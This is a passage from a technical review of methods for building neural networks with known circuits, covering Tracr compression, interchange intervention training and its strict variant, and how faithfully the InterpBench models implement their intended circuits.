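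The paper also describes a method for comparing two networks without naming any variables. The method makes variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect the answer, then checks whether a network resembles its own variants more than it resembles the other network's. Resemblance is measured by how well linear maps can turn each network's activations into the other's. The paper tested this on six hand-written programs that detect whether a list is a permutation of 1 to 10. The score averaged 0.43 among the four programs that sorted the list, and 0.01 between those four and the two that counted.

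None of those comparisons involved two programs that differed only in how they stored a variable, and the method might well treat such a pair as different. A linear map can turn the one-hot code into a number by giving the five dimensions weights of 0 to 4, but no linear map can do the reverse, because the five numbers lie on a line and the five one-hot vectors don't. The result would depend on whether other activations supplied the missing information.

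The same paper describes Tracr's compression as largely unfaithful to the original program, but that description refers to the low cosine similarity, so it is not independent evidence.

### A better check

Interchange interventions would test the second condition directly. For example, the sequence 1, 3, 5, 8, 9 is already in order, so its `target_pos` values are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. An experimenter could run the compressed model on 8, 3, 9, 1, 5 but replace the first MLP layer's output with its output on the ordered sequence. According to the program, every number should then stay where it is, so the model should return 8, 3, 9, 1, 5 unsorted.

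The test works for any code, because the replacement comes from the compressed model itself. If the MLP writes only a constant, the swap will change nothing, and the model will still sort the list.

To detect a bypass, one can also replace the first head's fractions while holding the MLP's output at its original value. The compiled model would still sort correctly, since its second head never uses the fractions directly. If the compressed model's answer changed, its second head would be using information that it does not use in the original program. This could happen even with a genuine numerical code, if the head used the fractions in place of $t^2$.

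Lindner and colleagues ran no interventions of this kind. Gupta and colleagues later made interchange interventions part of the training itself.

### Why the layer loss did not prevent the change

The layer loss discourages changes to `target_pos` but doesn't prevent them, so training can still produce a matrix that sorts well with a nonzero layer loss.

The way sort_unique counts probably makes this variable especially fragile. The fractions for positions 3 and 4 are 1/4 and 1/5, only 0.05 apart. If the MLP puts the boundary halfway between them, interference of 0.025 from other variables is enough to select the wrong bucket. Such an error is also hard to correct. Within a bucket, small changes in the input don't change the output, so gradient descent gets no signal about how to adjust the matrix.

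Baker found evidence that optimisation is part of the problem. He set the narrow stream of sort_unique to the same size as the compiled one, so no compression was necessary, and started the matrix at the perfect solution plus some noise. Training moved it closer to the solution but never fully removed the noise. Baker attributed this to the sparse inputs, which activate only a small part of the model at each step and leave most gradients at zero. When he trained on random vectors instead, the matrix converged to the right solution, but average accuracy across his test programs fell.

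Baker's experiments also showed that the layer loss can miss errors in the final answer, because it compares the layers' outputs before the matrix compresses them into the stream. The answer can match at this point and still be lost before the output step. On randomly generated programs compressed to half their original size, models trained with the layer loss alone agreed with the compiled model's answers 70.5% of the time on average, and many never agreed at all. Adding the output loss raised the average to 97.8%, because the matrix now kept the dimensions that held the answer instead of discarding them. The output loss does not protect `target_pos` in the same way, because it accepts any code that leads to the right order.

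### Freedom and faithfulness

These results come from a restrictive setup in which training could change only one shared matrix. Lindner and colleagues mention looser setups, each of which would weaken the link to the program in a different way.

If each layer had its own matrix, a single direction would no longer represent `target_pos` throughout the model, so researchers would need a new set of labels for each layer.

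Separate matrices for reading and writing would allow one-way interference. With a shared matrix $W$, `is_x` leaks into `tokens:x` exactly as much as `tokens:x` leaks into `is_x`, because $WW^T$ is symmetric. Each layer would instead receive $sWR$ if it used a separate reading matrix $R$, and $WR$ need not be symmetric. This could reduce harmful interference, but it would also let a layer read one variable in place of another.

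Unfreezing the layers' weights would change the compiled model the most. Neurons and heads could then share functions or take on new ones, as they may in natural models. The compiler would no longer guarantee what any component does, so researchers would have to establish it with tests.

Lindner and colleagues see the sort_unique result as a setback because the compiler's labels no longer describe exactly what the compressed model does, and an exact description was the main reason for compiling it. They also see it as an opportunity to learn which codes networks tend to use without reverse-engineering a whole network, since a researcher can start from a known program and examine only what training changed.

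So far the setback looks more substantial than the opportunity. One program with an uncertain change of encoding is weak evidence about which encodings networks tend to learn, and the frozen layers limit which encodings the model can use. Huang and colleagues instead start with a trained transformer, whose encodings were not restricted in this way. They rewrite it as a RASP program, then use causal interventions to find a small part of the program that is enough to do the task, though this takes more work.

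### Later attempts

Baker made the most extensive later attempt at this kind of compression. He wrote his own version because the original compression code was not public, and produced about 150,000 compressed models. He dealt with unreliable training partly by keeping only models with accuracy above 90% and a low loss. This removes the worst failures, but a model could pass both checks and still have changed one of its variables.

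Baker trained networks to recover programs from weights. They predicted 73% of program tokens correctly for compiled models, 66% for compressed models, and 60% for models he had retrained from scratch, but they almost never got a whole program right. Much of the program's structure apparently remains visible in the weights after compression. The decline in accuracy is hard to interpret because Baker had about 900,000 compiled models to train on but only 71,000 retrained from scratch.

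Bereska and colleagues also compressed a sorting program, but they measured how many features it used. Switching from a one-hot to a numerical code would lower that count, since five equally active one-hot dimensions count as five features and a single number counts as about one. But the count doesn't show which variable changed, and they did not examine `target_pos`. No later work appears to have tried to replicate the change of code in `sort_unique` or run the interventions that could confirm it.

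## How can a known circuit be trained into dense weights?

Researchers can train a known circuit into dense weights by using interchange interventions during training. An interchange intervention replaces a node's output on one input with its output on another. Researchers start with a randomly initialized network and assign each step of the algorithm to particular nodes. The algorithm determines the correct answer after each swap, and gradient descent adjusts the weights until the network gives that answer. Because the weights don't come from the compiler, nothing forces them to be mostly zero.

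*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced interchange intervention training (IIT) to give networks prior knowledge that could make up for gaps in the training data. Gupta and colleagues adapted the method to make test models for interpretability and found that it had to be stricter for that purpose.

### How interchange intervention training works

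In IIT, the high-level model is the known algorithm, written as a set of variables with a rule for computing each one. The low-level model is the network being trained. An alignment $\Pi$ assigns each variable $V$ of the algorithm to a set of nodes $\Pi(V)$ in the network. For frac_prevs, the alignment could assign `is_x` to the first MLP.

Each training step uses two inputs, a base $b$ and a source $s$:

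1. Run the algorithm on the source and record the value of $V$.
2. Run the algorithm on the base, but with $V$ set to the recorded value. The result is the target answer.
3. Run the network on the source and record the output of the nodes $\Pi(V)$.
4. Run the network on the base, but with those nodes set to their recorded output.
5. Compare the network's answer with the target and adjust the network's weights.

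If $\text{IntInv}(M, b, s, V)$ stands for the answer that model $M$ gives after such a swap, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(\text{IntInv}(H, b, s, V),\ \text{IntInv}(N, b, s, \Pi(V))\big),$$

where $H$ is the algorithm, $N$ is the network, and Loss is an ordinary measure of error such as squared error or cross-entropy.

The swap from the first section uses "bos x a c x" as the base and "bos a a a x" as the source. With `is_x` taken from the source, the program returns 0, 0, 0, 1/4. An untrained network won't return these values. If the swap didn't change its output from the base's usual 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, its mean squared error would be about 0.36.

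The gradient of this loss flows back through both runs of the network. The gradient through the base run trains the later layers to use the swapped-in value, and the gradient through the source run trains the earlier layers to produce a value that lowers the loss when swapped in.

The loss compares only answers, so the network can store `is_x` in any form. In Tracr's compression, by contrast, the layer loss penalises any departure from the compiler's own encoding. A network trained with IIT to sort numbers could store `target_pos` as a single number or a one-hot code, and either would count as correct if the network responded properly to swaps.

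### Why correct answers are not enough

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the need for IIT with a tiny network that computes "A and B". One hidden unit should represent A and the other B, but each also picks up a little of the other input:

$$h_1 = 0.45A + 0.05B, \qquad h_2 = 0.05A + 0.5B.$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is more than 1. It is correct on all four inputs, because the sum is 1.05 when A and B are both true and at most 0.55 otherwise.

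Now suppose the base is (false, true), the source is (true, false), and we replace the base's $h_1$ with the source's. The algorithm combines a true A from the source with a true B from the base, so it answers "true". The network adds 0.45 and 0.5, gets 0.95, and answers "false". No ordinary input produces this combination of hidden values, so training on ordinary inputs alone cannot directly correct the mistake.

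A network's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on aligned nodes for which it gives the algorithm's answer. This network gets 6 of the 32 possible swaps wrong, so its IIA is 81.25%. A single IIT update raised it to 100% without changing any answers on ordinary inputs.

Larger experiments also produced models that answered correctly but didn't match the algorithm internally. In one, Geiger and colleagues trained the language model BERT to judge how the meanings of two sentences are related. Adding training examples built with the algorithm gave excellent accuracy but very low IIA. IIT brought both close to 100%.

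The results also depended on which layer of BERT the researchers aligned with the algorithm's variable. IIT worked almost perfectly from layer 6 onwards, but less well in the first few layers. An alignment can therefore require the network to compute a value earlier than it easily can.

### The nodes that IIT never checks

IIT tests only the nodes in the alignment. A transformer usually has other nodes, and the IIT loss doesn't stop them from affecting the answer.

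Gupta and colleagues explain the problem with an algorithm that computes $3x + 2$ and a network of three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Suppose that the aligned node outputs $3x+2$, the two spare nodes output $x$ and $-x$, and the network adds all three. The spare nodes cancel, so the network is right for every $x$. With a base of 1 and a source of 4, the possible swaps give these results:

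| Node swapped | Network's answer | Answer it should give | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 + 1 − 1 = 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Aligned node, $3x+2$ | 14 + 1 − 1 = 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Spare node, $x$ | 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Spare node, $-x$ | 5 + 1 − 4 = 2 | 5 | 9 |

IIT tests only the swap in the second row, and the network gives the correct output there. It does so for every other base and source too, so the IIT loss is zero and IIA is 100%. Yet changing either spare node changes the answer.

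This would be a serious flaw in a benchmark. A tool that searched for the circuit by swapping nodes would correctly report that all three affect the answer, but it would lose marks because the benchmark's labels list only one.

The flaw does not contradict Geiger and colleagues' proof that zero IIT loss makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that matching interventions on the two have matching effects, because the proof covers only interventions on aligned nodes. Formal definitions of abstraction can also leave some variables unmatched. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes an alignment in which some low-level variables correspond to nothing in the algorithm and are "forgotten".

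On their project page, Gupta and colleagues argue that the proof does not fully meet the Beckers and Halpern definition that Geiger and colleagues cite, because that definition also covers interventions on the leftover nodes. They give a counterexample with zero IIT loss in which changing one leftover node flips the network's answer. The proof therefore establishes a weaker relation than a benchmark requires.

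### The strictness loss

Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) closes the gap by swapping spare nodes as well. If $v$ is a spare node and $y_b$ is the correct answer for the base, the added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \text{IntInv}(N, b, s, v)\big).$$

The algorithm has no variable that corresponds to $v$, so the right answer after the swap is the one for the base. In the $3x+2$ network, this loss is 9 for either spare node with a base of 1 and a source of 4. For a base $b$ and a source $s$, it is $(s-b)^2$, which is zero only when the two inputs are equal. Because the network adds its nodes' outputs, the loss can reach zero for every pair only if each spare node gives the same output on every input.

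A spare node's constant output need not be zero. If the aligned node computed $3x + 1$ and the spare nodes always output 2 and −1, the total would still be $3x+2$. Swapping a spare node would change nothing, and swapping the aligned node would still give 14. All the losses would be zero even though the aligned node does not compute the whole formula. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that spare nodes can contribute constants, and note that these nodes need to be constant only on inputs from the task and may behave differently on others.

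The matching score, strict interchange intervention accuracy (SIIA), is the share of swaps on spare nodes that leave the network's output unchanged. The $3x+2$ network with $x$ and $-x$ as its spare nodes has an IIA of 100%, but its SIIA is 0% if the base and source always differ.

Gupta and colleagues also tried to keep the spare nodes out of the computation by blocking gradients outside the circuit or freezing the spare nodes' weights. Neither worked as well as the strictness loss. They suggest this was because the networks started with random weights and had very small residual streams. A frozen spare node would keep adding noise to the few dimensions that the circuit needed, whereas the strictness loss could shrink the node's output.

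### Three losses and three updates

SIIT adds a third loss, which Geiger and colleagues had already proposed, for the network's answers when nothing is swapped:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}} = \sum_b \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ N(b)\big).$$

Without it, the network might do well on swaps but poorly on the task itself. In its original form, the algorithm repeats three updates for each batch of base and source inputs:

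1. **IIT update.** Choose a random variable of the algorithm, swap it in both models, and adjust the network's weights to bring its answer closer to the algorithm's.
2. **Strictness update.** Choose a random spare node, swap it in the network only, and adjust the weights to bring the answer closer to the correct one for the base.
3. **Behaviour update.** Run the network on the base without a swap, and adjust the weights to bring the answer closer to the correct one.

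A separate coefficient sets how much each loss counts. Training changes only the network's weights. The algorithm just supplies target answers, so gradients never have to pass through it, and it can be any program whose variables the researcher can overwrite.

The second and third updates have the same target, $y_b$. The behaviour loss trains the network to produce the answer using any of its nodes, while the strictness loss trains it to produce the same answer when one of the spare nodes carries information about the wrong input. The simplest way to satisfy both is to rely only on the circuit.

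The original algorithm swaps one node at a time, so it doesn't directly test whether the network responds correctly when several parts of the circuit or several spare nodes change together.

### From compiled model to dense network

To build InterpBench, Gupta and colleagues used models compiled by Tracr as the high-level models. Each compiled model's variables are its attention heads and MLPs, and it supplies both the correct answers and the answers after swaps. The low-level model is a new transformer that starts with random weights.

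Each layer of the compiled model corresponds to the same layer of the new one, and MLPs correspond to MLPs. The new model has more heads per layer, up to four, while compiled models usually have one or two. Gupta and colleagues match each compiled head with a randomly chosen head in the same layer, and the remaining heads become spare nodes.

With two MLPs and four heads in each of its two attention layers, the new network for frac_prevs would have ten nodes. The circuit needs only the first MLP and one head in the second attention layer, so the other eight nodes are spare. They include the whole first attention layer and the second MLP, both of which Tracr leaves empty. In the new network, the spare nodes can have ordinary nonzero weights as long as swapping their outputs doesn't change the answer.

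The new networks are also narrower, and their heads have half the internal dimension of the compiled model's. The width of the residual stream is the head dimension times the number of heads, and each MLP is four times as wide as the stream.

SIIT determines which heads and MLPs carry out the computation but not how they do so internally, so the circuit is known only down to the level of whole heads and MLPs. For example, a trained head might divide its computation between where it attends and what it copies differently from the compiled head.

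Gupta and colleagues trained each model on 20,000 to 120,000 random inputs, with a validation set a fifth of that size. They used cross-entropy loss for tasks with categorical answers and mean squared error for tasks with numerical ones. They optimised with Adam, using a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 512 inputs. Training usually took one to eight hours on a single NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card, which is much more computation than Tracr's compression needs.

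For the 16 main compiled circuits, training continued until both IIA and SIIA reached 100% on the validation data. This standard is demanding, but it doesn't prove that every possible swap works, since even 4,000 validation inputs give 16 million pairs of base and source for every node. Gupta and colleagues therefore ran further checks on the finished models, and the next section covers these.

### How reliably does the training work?

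The three losses compete, so their relative weights affect the result. Gupta and colleagues kept the weights of the IIT and behaviour losses at 1 and varied the strictness weight on four randomly chosen tasks, training for at most ten epochs. A strictness weight of 0.5 worked best on average. Lower values reduced SIIA because the spare nodes were less constrained, and higher values reduced IIA because training put less emphasis on following the circuit. Test scores fell by up to 20% when the weight was too low and by at most 10% when it was too high.

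The strictness weight had to differ between tasks. Nine of the 16 main models used 0.4, one used 0.5 and five used 1. Frac_prevs needed 10, even though it is one of the simplest programs, and the paper doesn't explain why.

The random seed also affected the results. In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues trained models for seven tasks, using ten random seeds at each of several strictness weights. After 20 passes through the data, scores varied by several percentage points between seeds for some tasks and hardly at all for others. Not every task reached 100%. Training a model for a new algorithm will therefore probably require trying several settings and seeds.

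Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, had less success with new programs. They wanted more known circuits to train a network to find circuits in other networks. They applied InterpBench's training procedure to 30 programs from TracrBench, a collection of RASP programs that GPT-4 wrote. One program took too long to compile, and 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their programs' answers on new inputs, which left eight usable models.

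The failure rate may overstate the difficulty. InterpBench had already taken 59 of TracrBench's 121 programs, so the remaining ones may have been harder than average. Tan and colleagues may also have spent less effort on tuning each model. Still, these networks failed the most basic test, which involves no swaps. A published collection like InterpBench contains the runs that worked, so its scores are weak evidence of how often the method fails.

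When training does work, researchers can repeat it to get many different networks for the same algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* used Gupta and colleagues' technique to train 100 networks, with varying architectures and weights, for each of its six permutation-checking programs. All 600 had an accuracy above 96%. A compiler can't provide this variety, because it always turns the same program into the same weights.

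### The revised procedure

The first version of InterpBench had 17 models, as Gupta and colleagues reported in July 2024. They later added 69 more, using changes to the training that Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso had suggested. The two procedures compare as follows:

| | 16 main compiled circuits | 69 later models |
|---|---|---|
| Updates per batch | Three, one for each loss | One, for the sum of the losses |
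| Spare nodes swapped at once | One | Each with a probability of 50% |
| Adam's two beta settings | 0.9 and 0.999 | 0.9 and 0.9 |
| Learning rate | Fixed at 0.001 | Falls steadily from 0.001 to 0.0002 |
| IIA and SIIA on validation data | 100% | Often slightly below 100% |

The first change is to sum the three losses and update the network on the total, instead of making a separate update for each. A separate update that improves one loss can make another worse, so the network may go back and forth between the three goals. An update on the summed loss takes all three into account. Gupta and colleagues report that this made training more stable.

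The lower second beta helps Adam converge on the summed loss. Adam scales each weight's steps using a running average of its squared gradients, and the second beta sets how far back that average reaches. At 0.999 it covers roughly the last thousand updates, and at 0.9 roughly the last ten. A shorter average plausibly suits SIIT because each update swaps different nodes, so a weight's gradients can change abruptly from one update to the next.

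Swapping a random half of the spare nodes addresses backup behaviour, in which one node compensates for a change to another, as some name-copying heads do in GPT-2 small. If training swaps only one spare node at a time, the others keep their original values and can help restore the correct answer.

Another version of the $3x+2$ network shows how such behaviour could escape the original losses. Suppose that two spare nodes, $p$ and $q$, both output $x$, and that a later step can also read $x$ directly from the input. The network's answer is

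$$(3x+2) - (p - x)(q - x).$$

The product is zero on ordinary inputs, so the answer is right. Swapping the aligned node also gives the right answer. With a base of 1 and a source of 4, swapping $p$ alone makes the product $3 \times 0$, and swapping $q$ alone makes it $0 \times 3$. The answer is still 5 in both cases, so the original strictness loss is zero. Swapping both makes the product 9 and the answer −4. The revised procedure swaps both in a quarter of its updates, so it would penalise this network heavily.

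Testing every combination of spare nodes would be impractical in larger networks. Eight spare nodes have 256 possible combinations, and each additional node doubles that number. Random sampling requires fewer tests, but it could miss a rare combination that matters only for a few inputs.

For the later models, Gupta and colleagues also tried other loss weights and trained for up to 3,000 passes through the data. Most of these models answer every validation input correctly but score just under 100% on swaps. For example, the model that counts how often each token occurs has an IIA of 99.919% and an SIIA of 99.623%.

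The 69 additions are less varied than one would expect from their number. Ten come from programs that Gupta and colleagues generated with GPT-4, and 59 from TracrBench. Many apply one operation to each number separately, such as doubling, squaring or cubing it. Programs like these can have the same circuit even though their calculations differ. Tan and colleagues found that 48 InterpBench models had the same circuits as eight others, and that one released model was defective.

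### A circuit written by hand

InterpBench also includes a model whose circuit did not come from Tracr. Gupta and colleagues wrote a simplified version of the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small for the Mary-and-John task, known as indirect object identification (IOI). The simplified version has three main steps:

1. A duplicate-token head looks for a repeated token and outputs the position where it first occurred, or −1 if nothing repeats.
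2. An S-inhibition head copies the token from that earlier position and passes it on. (The S stands for the subject of the sentence, which is the repeated name.)
3. A name-mover head raises the scores of all the names except the one it has been told to avoid.

For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the first step finds the earlier "John", the second passes on the name, and the third favours "Mary".

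These steps can serve as the high-level model because SIIT requires only that a researcher can run them and overwrite their results. If the base input is the sentence above and the source input repeats "Mary" instead, replacing the S-inhibition head's output on the base with its output on the source should make the model avoid "Mary" and answer "John".

The new network has six layers with four heads each and a residual stream of 64 dimensions. Gupta and colleagues trained it with the same algorithm and settings as the main compiled circuits, but adapted the losses to a language task. The IIT and strictness losses apply only to the last token, where the model has to predict the right person's name. An ordinary prediction loss applies to all the other tokens. The IIT and strictness losses have ten times the weight of the prediction loss, presumably so that the many other tokens don't outweigh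 them.

The alignment is coarser than for the compiled circuits. Each step corresponds to an entire layer and can be split among its four heads in any way, so the labels identify the layer where a step happens but not the heads that perform it.

The IOI model shows that SIIT can train a network to implement a circuit that nobody compiled, even one inspired by a real language model. It isn't evidence that GPT-2 small works this way, because Gupta and colleagues chose the three steps in advance and trained a different, much smaller network to follow them.

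## Do the trained models contain the circuit they were meant to have?

Swaps of single nodes suggest that the trained models contain the intended circuit, but tests that training did not include give more mixed results. Gupta and colleagues checked the 16 main compiled circuits by swapping, averaging and zeroing the outputs of nodes outside the circuit. Swapping the output of one of these nodes almost never changes an answer. Zeroing one sometimes changes many answers, and replacing all of them at once usually lowers accuracy.

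### Node effect

Every model in the comparison had an IIA of 100% on validation data, so the circuit nodes responded to swaps as the algorithm does. The open question was whether the other nodes mattered too. To answer it, Gupta and colleagues measured what they call node effect. If $y_b$ is the correct answer for a base input $b$, the effect of node $v$ for a source input $s$ is

$$\text{effect}_v(b, s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \text{IntInv}(N, b, s, v) \neq y_b, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

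The average effect over many pairs of inputs is the share of swaps that move the network away from the base's correct answer. In the frac_prevs swap from the first section, replacing the first MLP's output changes the answer, so the effect for that pair is 1. For numerical answers, a change counts only if it is at least 0.05.

A node outside the circuit should have an effect of 0. A circuit node can correctly have a low effect, because some steps of a program matter only for a few inputs. For example, the median circuit node has an effect of only 0.14 in the task of extracting the unique tokens from a sequence. Since IIA is 100%, swaps on the compiled model change its answers just as rarely.

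Node effect misses swaps that make the network less confident without changing its top answer. For tasks with categorical answers, there is a finer measure:

$$d_v = \frac{D_{\text{swap}} - D_{\text{base}}}{D_{\text{source}} - D_{\text{base}}}.$$

Each $D$ measures how far the network's predicted probabilities are from the correct answer for the base, using KL divergence. The three values come from a run with the swap, an ordinary run on the base and an ordinary run on the source. A score of 0 means the swap did no harm, and a score of 1 means it did as much harm as running the network on the source instead of the base.

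### Plain IIT against strict IIT

For comparison, Gupta and colleagues trained models with plain IIT, using the same set-up but no strictness loss. In plots of node effects for seven randomly chosen tasks, the IIT models consistently had nodes outside the circuit with high effects. In the SIIT models, the effects of outside nodes stayed close to 0, as in the compiled models. For five categorical tasks, the KL measure clearly separated nodes inside the circuit from those outside it in SIIT models, but not in IIT models. A network trained with plain IIT can therefore have perfect IIA and still compute part of its answer outside the circuit, as in the $3x+2$ example.

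Across all 16 tasks, the median outside node in an SIIT model has an effect of 0. On 12 of them, even the largest outside-node effect rounds to 0. On the other four, the largest effects are 0.09 for frac_prevs (case 3 in InterpBench), 0.04 for extracting unique tokens, and 0.01 for each of the remaining two. On 11 tasks, the median circuit node has an effect of 1.00.

An outside node with an effect of 0.09 is surprising in a model that finished training with an SIIA of 100%. The validation step may have been too coarse. It originally computed IIA for only one node per batch, and if it computed SIIA the same way, it could easily have missed a weak effect.

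The separation between circuit nodes and outside nodes fails on one task, the identity program, which returns its input unchanged, because at least one node in its circuit has an effect of 0. Since the IIA is perfect, the same node must also have no effect in the compiled model. A tool that searched for the circuit with swaps would leave this node out, and the benchmark would count the omission as an error.

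Still, these results are much cleaner than those for a circuit reconstructed by hand. Gupta and colleagues measured swap effects in GPT-2 small on 10,000 sentences from the Mary-and-John task, using the circuit that Wang and colleagues had proposed. Circuit nodes had an average effect of 0.028, compared with 0.009 for other nodes, and some outside nodes had larger effects than some circuit nodes. The small effects may come from redundancy, since other heads can often compensate for the one that is changed. The comparison leaves out the first MLP, which had an effect of 0.999, because Wang and colleagues did not study it. In InterpBench's model of the task, the median circuit node has an effect of 0.99 and no outside node exceeds 0.001.

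### Averages and zeros

Training also optimized the models' behavior under swaps, so other kinds of ablation are a more demanding test. The table gives results for the 16 main models. The middle columns show the effect of replacing only the most influential outside node, and the last two show the model's accuracy with every outside node replaced at once.

| Case | Task | One node: swap or mean | One node: zero | All nodes: accuracy with means | All nodes: accuracy with zeros |
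|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Fraction of "x" so far | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0% | 13.1% |
| 4 | Fraction of open minus fraction of close tokens | 0.00 | 1.00 | 52.5% | 24.8% |
| 8 | Identity | 0.01 | 0.00 | 63.2% | 63.4% |
| 11 | Count words by length | 0.00 | 0.11 | 96.7% | 88.7% |
| 13 | Trend of a number sequence | 0.00 | 0.00 | 95.9% | 94.3% |
| 18 | Label tokens by frequency | 0.01 | 0.11 | 94.9% | 91.3% |
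| 19 | Remove consecutive duplicates | 0.00 | 0.07 | 82.9% | 52.7% |
| 20 | Detect spam keywords | 0.00 | 0.10 | 100% | 99.5% |
| 21 | Extract unique tokens | 0.04 | 0.11 | 88.9% | 54.4% |
| 26 | Repeat each token incrementally | 0.00 | 0.01 | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 29 | Abbreviate each token | 0.00 | 0.00 | 74.1% | 89.1% |
| 33 | Odd or even token length | 0.00 | 0.00 | 91.3% | 90.0% |
| 34 | Ratio of vowels to consonants | 0.00 | 0.00 | 80.5% | 78.4% |
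| 35 | Alternate capital letters | 0.00 | 0.00 | 91.5% | 98.9% |
| 36 | Classify emojis by mood | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 37 | Reverse each word | 0.00 | 0.00 | 83.7% | 54.8% |

Swapping and mean ablation share a column because their maximum effects are identical after rounding. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that passes the swap test will probably pass mean ablation too. The strictness loss pushes nodes outside the circuit towards giving nearly the same output on every input. Such a node's average output is close to its usual output, so replacing one with the other has little effect on the network.

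Zero ablation also removes whatever a node contributes on every input. In half the tasks, at least one node outside the intended circuit matters under this test. In case 4, the median outside node has an effect of 0.75, and zeroing the most influential one changes every answer.

Constant contributions would produce this pattern. In the version of the $3x+2$ network with constant spare nodes, zeroing the node that always outputs 2 lowers every answer by 2, so its effect rises from 0 to 1. Case 4 is especially sensitive to this because its answers are numerical, and any shift of 0.05 counts as a change. A constant shift affects a categorical answer only if it changes which option scores highest.

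Gupta and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Most outside nodes with a high zero-ablation effect had small outputs that varied little. They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step directly to each node's output, and found that many nodes' results correlated with the model's actual answer. They say they do not yet understand the role of the final MLP in case 11, which has an effect of 0.11.

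They concede that the zero-ablation results may mean the circuits are "not entirely true", but add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Which reading is right depends on what the label is for. A constant output from nodes outside the circuit carries no information about the input, so it is compatible with a claim about which nodes compute the answer, but it undermines the stronger claim that the other nodes could be deleted.

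Case 20 shows that zeroing nodes can be misleading. Swapping the circuit's nodes changes every answer, but zeroing them changes none, while zeroing a node outside the circuit changes up to 10%. A tool that relied on zeroing would therefore rate outside nodes as more important than the circuit's own. This may be because the token embeddings already give the output step enough information to find the answer, and the circuit overrides them only when it carries a conflicting value. SIIT does not treat the embeddings as a node, so training would not prevent this.

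### Replacing every outside node at once

Researchers often test whether a proposed circuit in a trained model is faithful by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the model can still do the task. The SIIT models have mixed results on this test, even though their circuits are supposed to be known. Under mean ablation, half of the tasks keep about 89% accuracy or more, and two keep 100%. Four of the others fall to between 50% and 75%, and case 3 falls to zero.

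Gupta and colleagues reply that replacing many nodes at once can easily push a model's activations outside their normal range, and that trained models generally have the same problem. This is a reasonable explanation for the results of zeroing nodes, because zeroing removes every constant the circuit may have come to depend on.

The reply explains the results of replacing outputs with their means less well. If each outside node gave the same output on every input, its mean would equal that output, and replacing all the outputs with their means would leave the network unchanged. (This assumes a separate mean for each position in the sequence. A single mean over all positions could change the output of a node that depended only on position.) The loss of accuracy therefore suggests that some outside nodes still vary with the input, and that removing this variation from all of them at once matters.

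Small effects can add up in this way without appearing in any test of a single node. Suppose averaging any one of eight spare nodes shifts a numerical answer by 0.03. Each shift is below the 0.05 threshold, so each node's effect is recorded as 0, but averaging all eight could shift the answer by 0.24. Single-node tests could also miss the combined effect of several outside nodes if each can compensate for the loss of another.

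The revised procedure, which swaps several spare nodes at once, should reduce both problems. But the ablation results cover only the 16 older models, so it is unclear how much the new procedure helped. The later collection includes a version of frac_prevs for longer sequences, with an SIIA of 99.977%, but it doesn't include a test of that model with all nodes outside the circuit averaged.

A fairer test of the older models would replace the values of all nodes outside the circuit at once with their values on a second input. The network does produce these values, and they would be consistent with each other because they came from the same run.

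### How wrong is case 3?

An accuracy of 0% in case 3 makes the circuit look useless, but the figure depends on how close an answer has to be to count as correct. With the outside nodes averaged, the results at different tolerances are:

| Tolerance | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 28.9% |
| 0.25 | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 98.9% |

The higher scores can mislead because the answers are fractions between 0 and 1. With a tolerance of 0.5, a model that answered 0.5 to every input would score 100%, so a score of 98.9% at that tolerance is no evidence that the circuit works.

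The spacing of the possible answers suggests a more sensible limit. At the fourth letter of a sequence, the fraction of "x" can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1. If the error is below 0.125, the right fraction is still the nearest, whereas an error of 0.25 can give a neighbouring fraction instead. At a tolerance of 0.125, accuracy would be between 28.9% and 84.1%. The circuit alone may therefore get a fair share of the answers right, but it is far from reliable.

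After averaging, almost none of the outputs stayed within 0.05 of the correct values, which suggests that most shifted noticeably in a consistent direction. Random scatter around the correct values would have left some within that range. The network might still track the fraction but add an offset to it. Correlating the ablated outputs with the correct answers would test this, but Gupta and colleagues report only accuracy.

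Even with a generous tolerance, case 3 is the weakest of the 16 models. It has the most influential node outside the circuit under swaps, even though it needed by far the highest strictness weight in training.

### What the training leaves open

SIIT allows nodes outside the circuit to add constants, as case 4 probably illustrates, and constrains those nodes only on inputs from the task. On longer sequences or unfamiliar tokens, the labelled circuit may therefore no longer fully explain the model's behaviour.

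Training does not constrain the inside of each head either. Many tools for finding circuits treat a head's queries, keys and values as separate nodes (the first two determine where it attends, and the third what it copies), so the benchmark cannot be used to grade them at that level. Gupta and colleagues therefore merge the three, counting the whole head as selected if a tool selects any one of its inputs.

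Training guarantees less about the connections between nodes than about the nodes themselves. A swap replaces a node's entire output, which every later node can read, so training tests individual connections only through their combined effect on the final answer. It does not penalize a connection that carries information but never changes an answer.

### Failed copies and doubtful tasks

Tan and colleagues do not explain why 21 of the 30 programs they tried to add to InterpBench failed. The causes may include harder programs, less tuning, and poor generalisation from the training inputs. Their check reloaded each network from its saved weights, so a fault in saving or loading could also have caused some of the failures. A network that passes the check may still lack the intended circuit, because it can produce correct answers in another way.

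Tan and colleagues' work also gives a better idea of how many different tests InterpBench contains. They wanted to train a network on some circuits and test it on others, so they had to avoid splitting closely related models between the training and test sets. They treated two models as related if their programs were the same apart from names and constants, had the same structure, or provably behaved identically. They also counted models as related if their circuits were the same or matched after relabelling the components.

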